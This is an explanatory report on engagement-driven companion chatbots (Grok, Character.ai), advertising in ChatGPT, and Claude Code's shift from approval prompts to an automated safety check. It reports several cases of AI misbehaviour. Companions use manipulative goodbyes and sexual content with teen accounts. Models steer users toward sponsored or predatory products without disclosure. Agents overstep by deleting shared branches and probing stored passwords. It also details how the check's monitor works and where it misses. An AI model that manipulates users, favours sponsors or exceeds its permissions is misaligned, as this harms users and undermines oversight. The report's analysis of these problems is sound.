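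On 9 January xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for the abuse. About a week later it limited edits of real people, but only where such images were illegal. Common Sense Media could still easily get revealing deepfakes from a free account, and the Post found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app. California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff.

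According to the market research firm Sensor Tower, daily downloads of Grok were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December. The publicity may have caused the rise, though Musk was also promoting a new model at the time. Either way, the scandal did not drive away more customers than Grok gained. Most of the harm was an externality because it fell on the women in the photographs, who did not need to be Grok users and had no subscription to cancel.

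The goal of increasing user active seconds explains the companions better than the image tools, because editing a photograph takes only moments. xAI more likely released the image tools to attract more users of any kind. Some former employees thought so, but none of the published documents shows why xAI released the tools with so few limits.

### Features that bring users back

Besides using manipulative goodbyes to prolong a conversation, some companion chatbots have features designed to start the next one. When Common Sense Media tested Grok between November 2025 and January 2026, it found that users unlocked clothing for their companion by keeping up a "streak" of regular visits. They reached higher relationship levels by spending time talking and by doing things the companion "liked". Phone notifications invited them to continue conversations, including sexual ones. Full access to the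 companions required a subscription. An analysis for the California Legislature describes other chatbots that send messages such as "I miss you" to people who have stopped using them.

A streak gives people a reason to return even on days when they don't want to talk, because they lose the streak if they miss a day. Mobile games also use streaks, but in a companion app, a user who misses a day may feel that they are neglecting someone.

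Common Sense Media tested Grok using accounts for ages 13 to 17. Grok's website never asked for an age, and the app accepted whatever birth date the user entered. Teenagers who entered their real birth date got a single companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began to answer in the voices of the adult companions and to produce sexual content. When a tester asked a companion to talk "all night", it agreed at once. The testers were looking for failures, so their results show what a teenager could encounter on Grok but not how often.

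The farewell experiments included only adults, and De Freitas and his colleagues call for research on adolescents, who make up a large share of companion users and may be easier to influence. Some of the most serious allegations about young users come from lawsuits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) describes the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion on Character.ai. When he mentioned suicide, the chatbot objected, but it also wrote "I would die if I lost you." In another case, a 17-year-old complained that his parents limited his screen time, and a chatbot suggested that "they didn't deserve to have kids".

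A lawsuit gives one side's account, and neither case shows what would have happened without the app. But the reply to Setzer closely resembles the "emotional neglect" type in the farewell study, and a child in distress is much less able to dismiss such a reply than a paid adult volunteer.

Chatbots also give people support they value. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support. Most had begun with practical tasks and drifted into personal subjects. Some could not afford therapy, and others did not want to burden their friends. They liked getting an immediate answer without being judged, though some kept using the chatbots despite worrying about becoming dependent. The sample was small and included only people who already used chatbots this way every week. De Freitas has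 also found that companion chatbots can reduce loneliness. These benefits do not seem to depend on features that prolong use, such as streaks or pleas not to leave.

### How far the laws regulate design

Restricting these features is difficult for lawmakers in a way that restricting an autoplay button isn't, because much of a companion's design consists of words. A rule against manipulative goodbyes also limits what a chatbot may say. An early draft of California's first companion law, SB 243, would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that this requirement raised free-speech questions. The final law relies mostly on disclosures and reminders.

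| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main rules on prolonged use |
|---|---|---|
| New York's first companion law | In force since November 2025 | A reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A break reminder every three hours for users known to be minors |
| California's SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start on 1 July 2027 | Time limits for under-18s, with notifications and memory off by default |
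| New York's S. 9051-B | Signed 28 October 2026; starts on 1 January 2027 | A ban on flattery, simulated companionship and some emotional content for under-18s |

Neither of the two laws already in force stops a companion chatbot from using manipulative pleas to keep an adult from leaving, as long as it delivers the required reminders. New York's first law also requires companies to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis centre (WSHU, 2025), and SB 243 has a similar requirement.

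Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). The text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day across all of a company's companion chatbots. Only a parent can change these defaults. The limits apply regardless of what the chatbot says, so they regulate its design.

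The law also regulates what the chatbot says. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, using excessive flattery, or presenting a purchase as necessary to keep the relationship going. The law doesn't mention streaks or relationship levels, but companies must assess risks before each release and might have to address these features as a result.

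Enforcement will be uneven. Public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation, and families can sue over actual harm. But companies with annual revenue under $500 million do not need an independent audit until 2032, which probably exempts many companion apps until then. There also appears to be a six-month gap, because the law deletes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new rules start six months later.

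Under the new rules, companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. When a device supplies no age signal, California's proposed regulations would not accept self-declared ages, the method Grok's app used.

New York's ban restricts more of the conversation itself. Before the governor signed it, the law firm Fox Rothschild listed its prohibitions, which include emotional appeals, unprompted emotional questions, and the use of personal information that a child shared more than twelve hours earlier. The engagement clause in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* covers only outputs that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the companion's safety guardrails, so a harmless-looking attempt to prolong the conversation might not violate it.

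The chatbot message "One more thing" is hard to classify under both states' laws. It doesn't openly discourage a break, as "You're leaving already?" arguably does, and a chatbot that sends it isn't claiming to have feelings. New York's rule against unprompted emotional content might cover it, depending on how a court interprets "emotional".

The breadth of New York's wording has drawn criticism. A policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, argued that the bill would effectively eliminate personalised AI tutoring and push minors towards unregulated foreign apps. Its members have an interest in weaker rules, but the objection has some merit, because a tutor that remembered from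 last week that a pupil gets anxious about fractions might break the twelve-hour rule.

All four laws leave the manipulative goodbye largely unrestricted for adults, although De Freitas and his colleagues showed that it works on them. General consumer protection law may apply more broadly. In October 2026 eight states used it to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

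## Advertising in ChatGPT

A companion app earns more when people stay longer, and a chatbot with ads could also earn more by changing what it recommends. OpenAI's managers recognised this conflict of interest well before they sold any ads. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) recalls that AI companies used to describe chat advertising as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", both phrases used by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. When OpenAI announced a test of ads in January 2026, it also published rules meant to stop advertisers from influencing ChatGPT's answers.

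### The promises of January 2026

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles. The first ties advertising to the company's mission of making AI widely available. The second is that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and always appear separately, with a label. OpenAI also promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalisation, and always offer a way to avoid ads. Finally, it said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and promised to put users' trust ahead of revenue.

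OpenAI's promise about time rules out the metric that xAI reportedly used for Grok, but not the count of returning users that OpenAI's product team tracked. Each returning user is another chance to show an ad. OpenAI could therefore keep this promise and still have a commercial reason to make ChatGPT habit-forming.

The case for ads is based on the cost of serving the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. If nobody paid for free users, OpenAI would have to limit their use, give them a weaker model or lose more money. Ads appear on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

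*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) tests this argument in an economic model of a single AI company that chooses its quality, ads and prices together. In the model, advertising can pay for a useful service for people who would get none if the company sold only subscriptions. But it can leave other users worse off, including those who never see an ad. Ads make the middle plans worse, so the company can charge premium customers more for the same service because their alternative is less attractive. The model assumes a monopoly, whereas ChatGPT subscribers who dislike the price can switch to Claude or Gemini. Still, it suggests that the free-access argument is sound for the poorest users and weaker for people on a plan like Go.

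### How a conversation leads to an ad

OpenAI described its ad system in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the main steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. Similar subjects get similar numbers.
2. An index compares these with the available ads and retrieves approximate matches.
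3. A language model trained for this job interprets the chat and nominates candidates. It can follow what a user wants over several messages, as Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, explains.
4. Filters check each candidate's eligibility, relevance and likely engagement, apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, and manage budgets.
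5. An auction chooses the ad and sets the price. The language model decides neither.
6. A last check can suppress an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. In a standard auction of this kind, the software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose someone is planning a trip to Japan, and three advertisers bid for a click:

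| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Bid × relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage maker | $2.00 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Hotel site | $1.20 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Rail pass seller | $1.00 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The hotel site wins and pays 0.90 ÷ 0.8, or about $1.13. The luggage maker bids the most but comes last, so a high bid alone isn't enough to place an ad in an unrelated conversation.

OpenAI runs the advertising services, models and code separately from the system that writes the answer, so the answer still arrives on time if the ad system fails. This separation is a better safeguard than telling a single model to ignore the ads, because a model can't favour ads that aren't in its input. But the same company still decides both how to train the answering model and how much money it needs from advertising.

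### Expansion since February

The test began in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI has since widened it quickly.

| 2026 | Reach | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| February | United States | Labelled ads below answers; advertisers pay per thousand views |
| March | Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced | |
| May | Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea announced | Self-service buying, payment per click, tracking of purchases |
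| August | More than 40 countries | Some health and finance ads allowed |
| September | | Test of sponsored agents that users can talk to |
| October | 89 countries | Visual ads, more measurement partners, outside checks on ad placement |

Ad revenue reached a rate of roughly $100 million a year within six weeks, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and $1 billion a year by the end of August. Fortune (2026) reported in January that OpenAI expected "low billions" from ads over the year. That now looks unlikely despite the fast growth, because the August rate amounts to only about $83 million a month.

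The change in how advertisers pay affects OpenAI's incentives more than the number of countries where ads run. Advertisers at first paid for views, so OpenAI earned the same whether or not anybody responded. In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click and tools that record what people do afterwards on the advertiser's site (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI reported that by August most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed at outcomes such as purchases. The company now has a financial interest in what users do after they read an answer.

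OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published on 5 October, announced more tools of this kind and said ChatGPT was reaching 1.2 billion people a week. It also introduced ads with pictures of products in use. OpenAI planned to start by showing these while ChatGPT was generating an image. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) relays some of the results OpenAI chose to publicise, including that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 per cent less for each new customer than its average for paid search.

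*ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advertisers could pay only about $0.26 per click in ChatGPT to do as well as they do on Google, yet one known account paid $1.72. That account may not be typical, but if advertisers generally get less for their money than they do from Google, OpenAI must either lower its prices or make the ads work better. OpenAI also has unsold ad space, and in November it signed deals with two advertising technology firms to find more buyers, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*.

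OpenAI has relaxed one of its early limits on ads. In January it said ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reports that the company began accepting some health and finance ads in August and had changed its ad rules four times since March. This did not break a promise, because OpenAI had applied the January limit to the test but had not included it in the five principles. In October it said its safeguards still helped keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations.

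### Who sees the ads

Four researchers audited ChatGPT's advertising from outside and published the results in August as *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*. They created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up, and held more than 127,000 conversations. These produced 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three ads per hundred conversations. Three of the researchers later summarised the work for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

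Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads, whatever race they represented. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports an odds ratio of 0.98 for each additional $1,000 of median household income, so a $50,000 increase would reduce the odds of seeing an ad to about 36 per cent of what they were (0.98⁵⁰). The researchers found no significant effect of race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question.

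The study couldn't establish why income mattered. Advertisers may have targeted poorer areas, or the simulated residents may have talked about things that attract more ads. Among real users the gap could be wider, because richer people can more easily afford an ad-free plan.

### Direct influence on answers

Advertising influences ChatGPT directly if an ad changes an answer, such as when the chatbot recommends a hotel site because the site is an advertiser. The auditors found that ads were clearly separate from the answers on the screen, but the answers themselves could still be biased toward advertisers.

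Outsiders can test for such a bias by asking the same question from free accounts with ads and from free accounts that have opted out, then counting how often each group's answers recommend an advertiser. Because answers vary by chance, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 20 to 25 per cent, researchers would need about 1,100 answers from each group, far fewer than the audit collected.

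Experiments on other systems show that a suggestion in the system prompt can be enough to bias a model's recommendations. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models run a simulated flight-booking service. The system prompt suggested, but did not require, that the model favour airlines that paid the company a commission. The model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent.

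On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64 per cent of users who seemed well off and 49 per cent of those who seemed poor. One could read this as consideration for people who can't afford to overpay, or as charging customers as much as they can afford. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory lender, 71 per cent of the time.

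The results suggest that the models themselves offer users only weak protection. However, the researchers did not test ChatGPT's own ad system, companies have since replaced most of the models tested, and booking sites that promote their partners are nothing new. ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI to keep similar lines out of the system prompt and advertising out of the answering model's training. Ordinary capability tests might not reveal a change, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting a chatbot to serve ads lowered its performance by only about 2 per cent on certain benchmarks.

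Users have a partial defence. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight experiment on twelve models and found that a user request of about thirty tokens removed the preference for sponsors. The request did not stop models from recommending harmful sponsored products, and people who trust the chatbot have no reason to make it.

To measure the effect on people, Salvi and colleagues secretly labelled a random fifth of the books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from it. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five AI models.

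| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intention | 40.7% | 9.5% |

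The difference between the search page and the neutral chatbot was not statistically significant, so moving ads into a chat did little by itself to change how often people chose sponsored books. They chose them more often when the model tried to persuade them, and labels barely reduced this effect. Because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, people who chose one did not necessarily get a worse book. They were about as likely as others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Once they learned what had happened, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points.

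OpenAI's current ads, which appear below an independent answer, resemble the experiment's neutral listing. If the company keeps that design, it avoids the most powerful kind of influence in the experiment. The agents it began testing in September are closer to the labelled persuasion. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how users who click on an ad can start a conversation with a business-sponsored agent. The user's choice to talk to a seller matters, but the experiment suggests that knowing the agent is a seller may not make it much less persuasive.

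### Indirect influence on the product

Advertising influences ChatGPT indirectly if the revenue affects which topics, answer lengths and features OpenAI develops, even though no ad changes any particular answer. Suppose the company tests two styles of travel advice. One answers in a single reply, while the other offers several options and asks what the user prefers, which typically takes three replies. If each reply is equally likely to carry an ad, the second style will show about three times as many ads. A manager who takes revenue into account will prefer it, even though no advertiser has influenced any answer.

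Advertising could likewise influence the topics on which OpenAI tries to improve ChatGPT. Southern's *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (2026) reports that ads have also become more common in American desktop users' conversations about retail. Better shopping advice would therefore bring in more money than better advice about bereavement, where OpenAI's rules should prevent ads.

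There is good evidence that advertisers' wishes affect the ad system. In May OpenAI described better measurement as one of the features advertisers requested most, and *OpenAI moves to make ChatGPT Ads more measurable* (Scanlon, 2026) presents the October changes as responses to their complaints. No published evidence shows that advertising has changed the length of answers or the features OpenAI builds for users. Advertisers pay for clicks and sales, though OpenAI executive Denise Dresser told AdExchanger in June that the company wanted people to judge its ads by whether they helped users get things done.

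Outsiders can observe which topics carry ads, how long answers are and which features OpenAI releases, but not the reasons for these choices. If answers grew longer after February, the cause might be advertising, a new model or users' preferences, and only OpenAI's test results and launch decisions could show which. The company has invited DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science to develop evaluations of its placement safeguards. These evaluations are meant to assure brands that ads won't appear beside unsuitable conversations. That is useful to advertisers and some vulnerable users, but it doesn't test whether revenue affects the product.

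### Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, an economist, had spent two years at OpenAI working on how to build and price its models. She resigned on the day the ad test began and explained why in an essay in The New York Times. She wrote that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had nothing to sell them. She argued that ads drawing on this record could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She did not think advertising was immoral, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run.

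Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because a growing advertising business would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. She pointed out that Facebook had once promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, and had broken both promises. She proposed alternatives, such as free access subsidised by businesses that profit from AI, or an independent body with binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations.

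John Battelle, who has written about the search industry for decades, read OpenAI's launch announcement as allowing such a change. The announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, promises independent answers but also says the company will develop "additional formats, objectives and buying models". In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), Battelle compared the modest early ads to the ones Google and Facebook started with. An OpenAI advertising executive has since said, in the interview *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, that the company wants its ads to be "very native", meaning closely fitted to what the user is doing.

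OpenAI has publicly responded to such fears by saying that its principles are permanent and the results are good. Its launch announcement says that independent answers, private conversations and user control "will always remain true". In March, without publishing the figures, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed the ads.

Trust is also a poor measure of whether an answer is independent. In the ebook experiment, fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when the chatbot was trying to persuade them. If ChatGPT's answers began to favour advertisers, most users would probably still trust them, and OpenAI's metric would not change. Hitzig's prediction about later ads remains unproven. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI has kept ads out of the answers, but it has loosened the limits on subject matter and tied more of its income to users'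 purchases.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic announced in early 2026 that Claude would remain ad-free. It promised no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on Claude's responses and no unrequested product placements. The first promise goes further than OpenAI's, and outsiders can easily check it. Without advertisers, Anthropic also avoids the indirect influence that is hard to detect in ChatGPT.

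The decision was also good business. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic promoted it with Super Bowl commercials that implicitly contrasted Claude with ChatGPT. Altman called the commercials dishonest because they showed a chatbot slipping sales pitches into its advice, which OpenAI's rules forbid. He added that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. That criticism has some merit, since businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic therefore gives up much less than OpenAI would by refusing ads, and it has far fewer free users to support.

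Anthropic's promise covers conversations with Claude, but other companies also build products on Anthropic's models. Wu and colleagues simulated such a product in their tests. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models that recommended the expensive flight least often, but it failed 98 per cent of the time to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored.

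## Coding agents and the removal of approval prompts

Anthropic's business customers tend to pay more when Claude does more work, so the company has a reason to build agents rather than tools that wait for the next request. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can edit a program, run it and publish the result. Until August 2026, it asked users for approval by default before most of these steps. The same model works more like an agent and less like a tool when these prompts are off, so the default had a large effect on how closely people supervised it.

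### Why buyers might prefer agents

Some researchers have proposed making advanced AI safer by building only tools, so that a person carries out or approves every action. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues on economic and technical grounds that this restraint won't last. The economic argument is that customers care more about arriving than about getting good directions.

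The economic argument for removing approval prompts is that waiting for a person slows the work. Suppose a coding task takes 40 minutes, half for the AI's work and half for a programmer's approvals. Removing the approvals doubles the speed. If a later model does its share ten times faster, the task takes 22 minutes with approvals and 2 without, an elevenfold difference. Approvals therefore slow the work by a larger factor as the AI gets faster.

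The person may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a human and a chess program play as a team, the humans at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, more and more games were decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure for it to remain.

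The technical argument is that an agent can do anything a tool can, because it can answer without taking any action, so the best agent should be at least as capable as the best tool. It may be more capable, because it can also choose which data to study or run an experiment when it is uncertain.

Critics reply that tools and agents are good at different things. A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, which involves no actions, and needs comparatively little further training to become a chatbot or an agent. Specialised systems could also improve one another without a general agent in charge. These critics accept that agents are useful and that companies will build them, so their reply weakens the technical argument much more than the economic one.

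Errors are a bigger problem for the economic argument. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson point out that an automated system has to be nearly flawless to be useful, whereas a tool can help an expert even if it makes mistakes. Saving 20 minutes of approvals isn't worth it if the agent deletes a database once a month. Buyers will therefore probably prefer agents for work where mistakes are rare or easy to undo. Programming fits unusually well, since tests catch many faults and programmers keep earlier versions of their files. That may partly explain why software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions on Anthropic's public API, as reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026).

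### How much growth agents might bring

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates what an economy would give up by refusing agents. It compares two extreme futures up to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In "Agent World", AI can replace both, and firms can create more agents by buying more computing power.

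Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Agent World grew by an average of 5.8 per cent a year and Tool World by 2.0 per cent, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points, and Tool World grew faster in about 2 per cent of the runs. By 2045 Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that figure. At the average growth rates, it would be only about twice as large after 20 years.

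Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defined the two worlds. The size of the human population limits growth in Tool World, but Sytsma removes that limit for agents and assumes that each one is at least as productive as a human worker. He also assumes that developers have solved safety and alignment, and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or unrest. The 3.8 points are therefore an estimate of what safe agents could add, and don't show that a society would gain by accepting unsafe ones.

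According to the report, Tool World would be the better choice if the safety and other benefits that its model leaves out were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low threshold because the harm avoided could include human extinction.

The model also offers little support for removing approval prompts in particular. Most of the extra growth comes from runs in which agents make up nearly the whole research workforce. In runs where they stay below a quarter of the workforce, the gains are marginal.

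### Does the market favour replacing workers?

Gwern expects buyers to choose agents because agents are better. Acemoglu and his fellow economists argue that firms may choose automation even when it is worse for the economy. They describe two imaginary AI products for aircraft maintenance. One gives instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could follow, and its makers hope eventually to replace that worker too. The other suggests tests to a trained mechanic and helps with difficult diagnoses, which makes the mechanic's expertise more valuable. They call the second kind "pro-worker" and believe that companies invest too little in it.

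One reason is that managers gain by making workers easier to replace. Suppose a firm has revenue of $10 million and pays its skilled staff $6 million, which is $2 million more than they could earn elsewhere. Its profit is $4 million. With an automated system, revenue would fall to $9.5 million, but the system would cost $4.5 million to run, so profit would rise to $5 million. The owners would gain $1 million and the workers would lose $2 million. The firm therefore has a reason to buy the system even though it would leave owners and workers together $1 million worse off.

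Developers then build what these customers want. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the leading AI companies already know how to make and sell automation, and that many people in the field see its highest goal as building a machine that exceeds all human abilities.

Their claim that firms neglect pro-worker tools is, as they acknowledge, an informal assessment. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects more broadly that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will help workers, and that the paper doesn't specify which cost the market fails to price. He points out that education also makes expertise less scarce, but few people consider it bad for workers.

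Claude Code illustrates the difficulty. In Second Thoughts' *45 Thoughts About Agents*, a programmer describes returning to coding because the agent had become good enough to use without editing or even looking at the code. The agent restored one person's lost ability and may have lowered the price of a skill that others spent years acquiring. Gans is right that the label doesn't settle such cases. But the firm example shows that strong sales don't prove an automated product is the most productive one available.

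### How people used Claude Code's approval prompts

Claude Code originally asked users by default to approve each command or file change. Programmers who used it for long periods saw dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of them. But when Claude presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

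A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. If 99 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99 per cent of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because it is dangerous. The comparison does show that users exercised judgment when Claude asked about something they cared about and could easily assess.

Many users had also reduced the number of prompts they saw. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules covered almost any command. About 62 per cent had at some point switched the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with no prompts at all. The original default no longer gave these users much protection.

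In its autonomy study, published in February, Anthropic examined how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between starting and stopping) compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble.

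That is plausible, though the experienced users were unusually active. The analysis covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may come from the kind of person who becomes a heavy user rather than from experience. Users also interrupt after Claude has started to act, which is soon enough to stop a bad edit but may be too late to stop a deletion. Even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without intervening, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

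The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. Because the increase was smooth and didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them, though the study can't show how much of that autonomy would be safe. Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which gave users some protection even when they weren't watching closely.

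Anthropic used these findings to advise lawmakers against requiring human approval for every action, a rule that would have slowed its product. It said the requirement would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

### How the automated check works

Anthropic introduced an alternative, called auto mode, in March 2026. In this mode a second AI model reviews risky actions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

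1. Steps that users can easily undo, such as ordinary edits to a project's files, go ahead at once.
2. For riskier actions, the second model reads the user's messages and the proposed action and makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. It doesn't see Claude's own explanations, so Claude can't talk it into approving.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again more carefully.
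4. If it still blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the decision returns to the user.

Separate software screens what Claude reads for planted instructions, such as a web page with hidden text telling it to send away a password.

The check mainly targets what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, when an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. For example, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program), and it deleted copies on a shared server. The blog post *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026) describes a smaller case, in which Claude had trouble uploading a file and tried to look through the passwords stored on the computer to find out why. The check blocked this, and Claude left that step to the user. At Anthropic, the check has stopped Claude from deleting training jobs in progress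 on hundreds of chips.

The two-stage design trades some safety for fewer interruptions. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 per cent of real overeager ones. Adding the more careful second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

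Users had already shown that they turn off a safeguard that interrupts them too often, so the looser version may protect more people in practice, although an engineer who cared only about blocking dangerous actions would have kept the stricter one.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual paid plans and Team plans on 14 August 2026, except where people had chosen their own default. According to Timwei, Anthropic extended this default to all plans on 25 September. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most other Claude apps on individual and Team plans. By early December, it was the built-in starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

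### The test with 1,053 people

To compare the check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks with Claude Code, approving its actions as usual. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring.

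They blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same ones. Anthropic's figures give this breakdown:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the automated check and the person would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. Having these testers approve every step therefore added almost nothing.

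Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop supports Anthropic's argument that people tire of approving commands. But fatigue is only part of the problem, since testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The main weakness of the test is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little reason to protect the files. A programmer whose own company could lose its customer records might read more carefully, though people who know they are in a study often try harder than usual. The gap is so large that a moderate change in attention wouldn't close it, but the 13.6 per cent shouldn't be taken as the rate for programmers at work.

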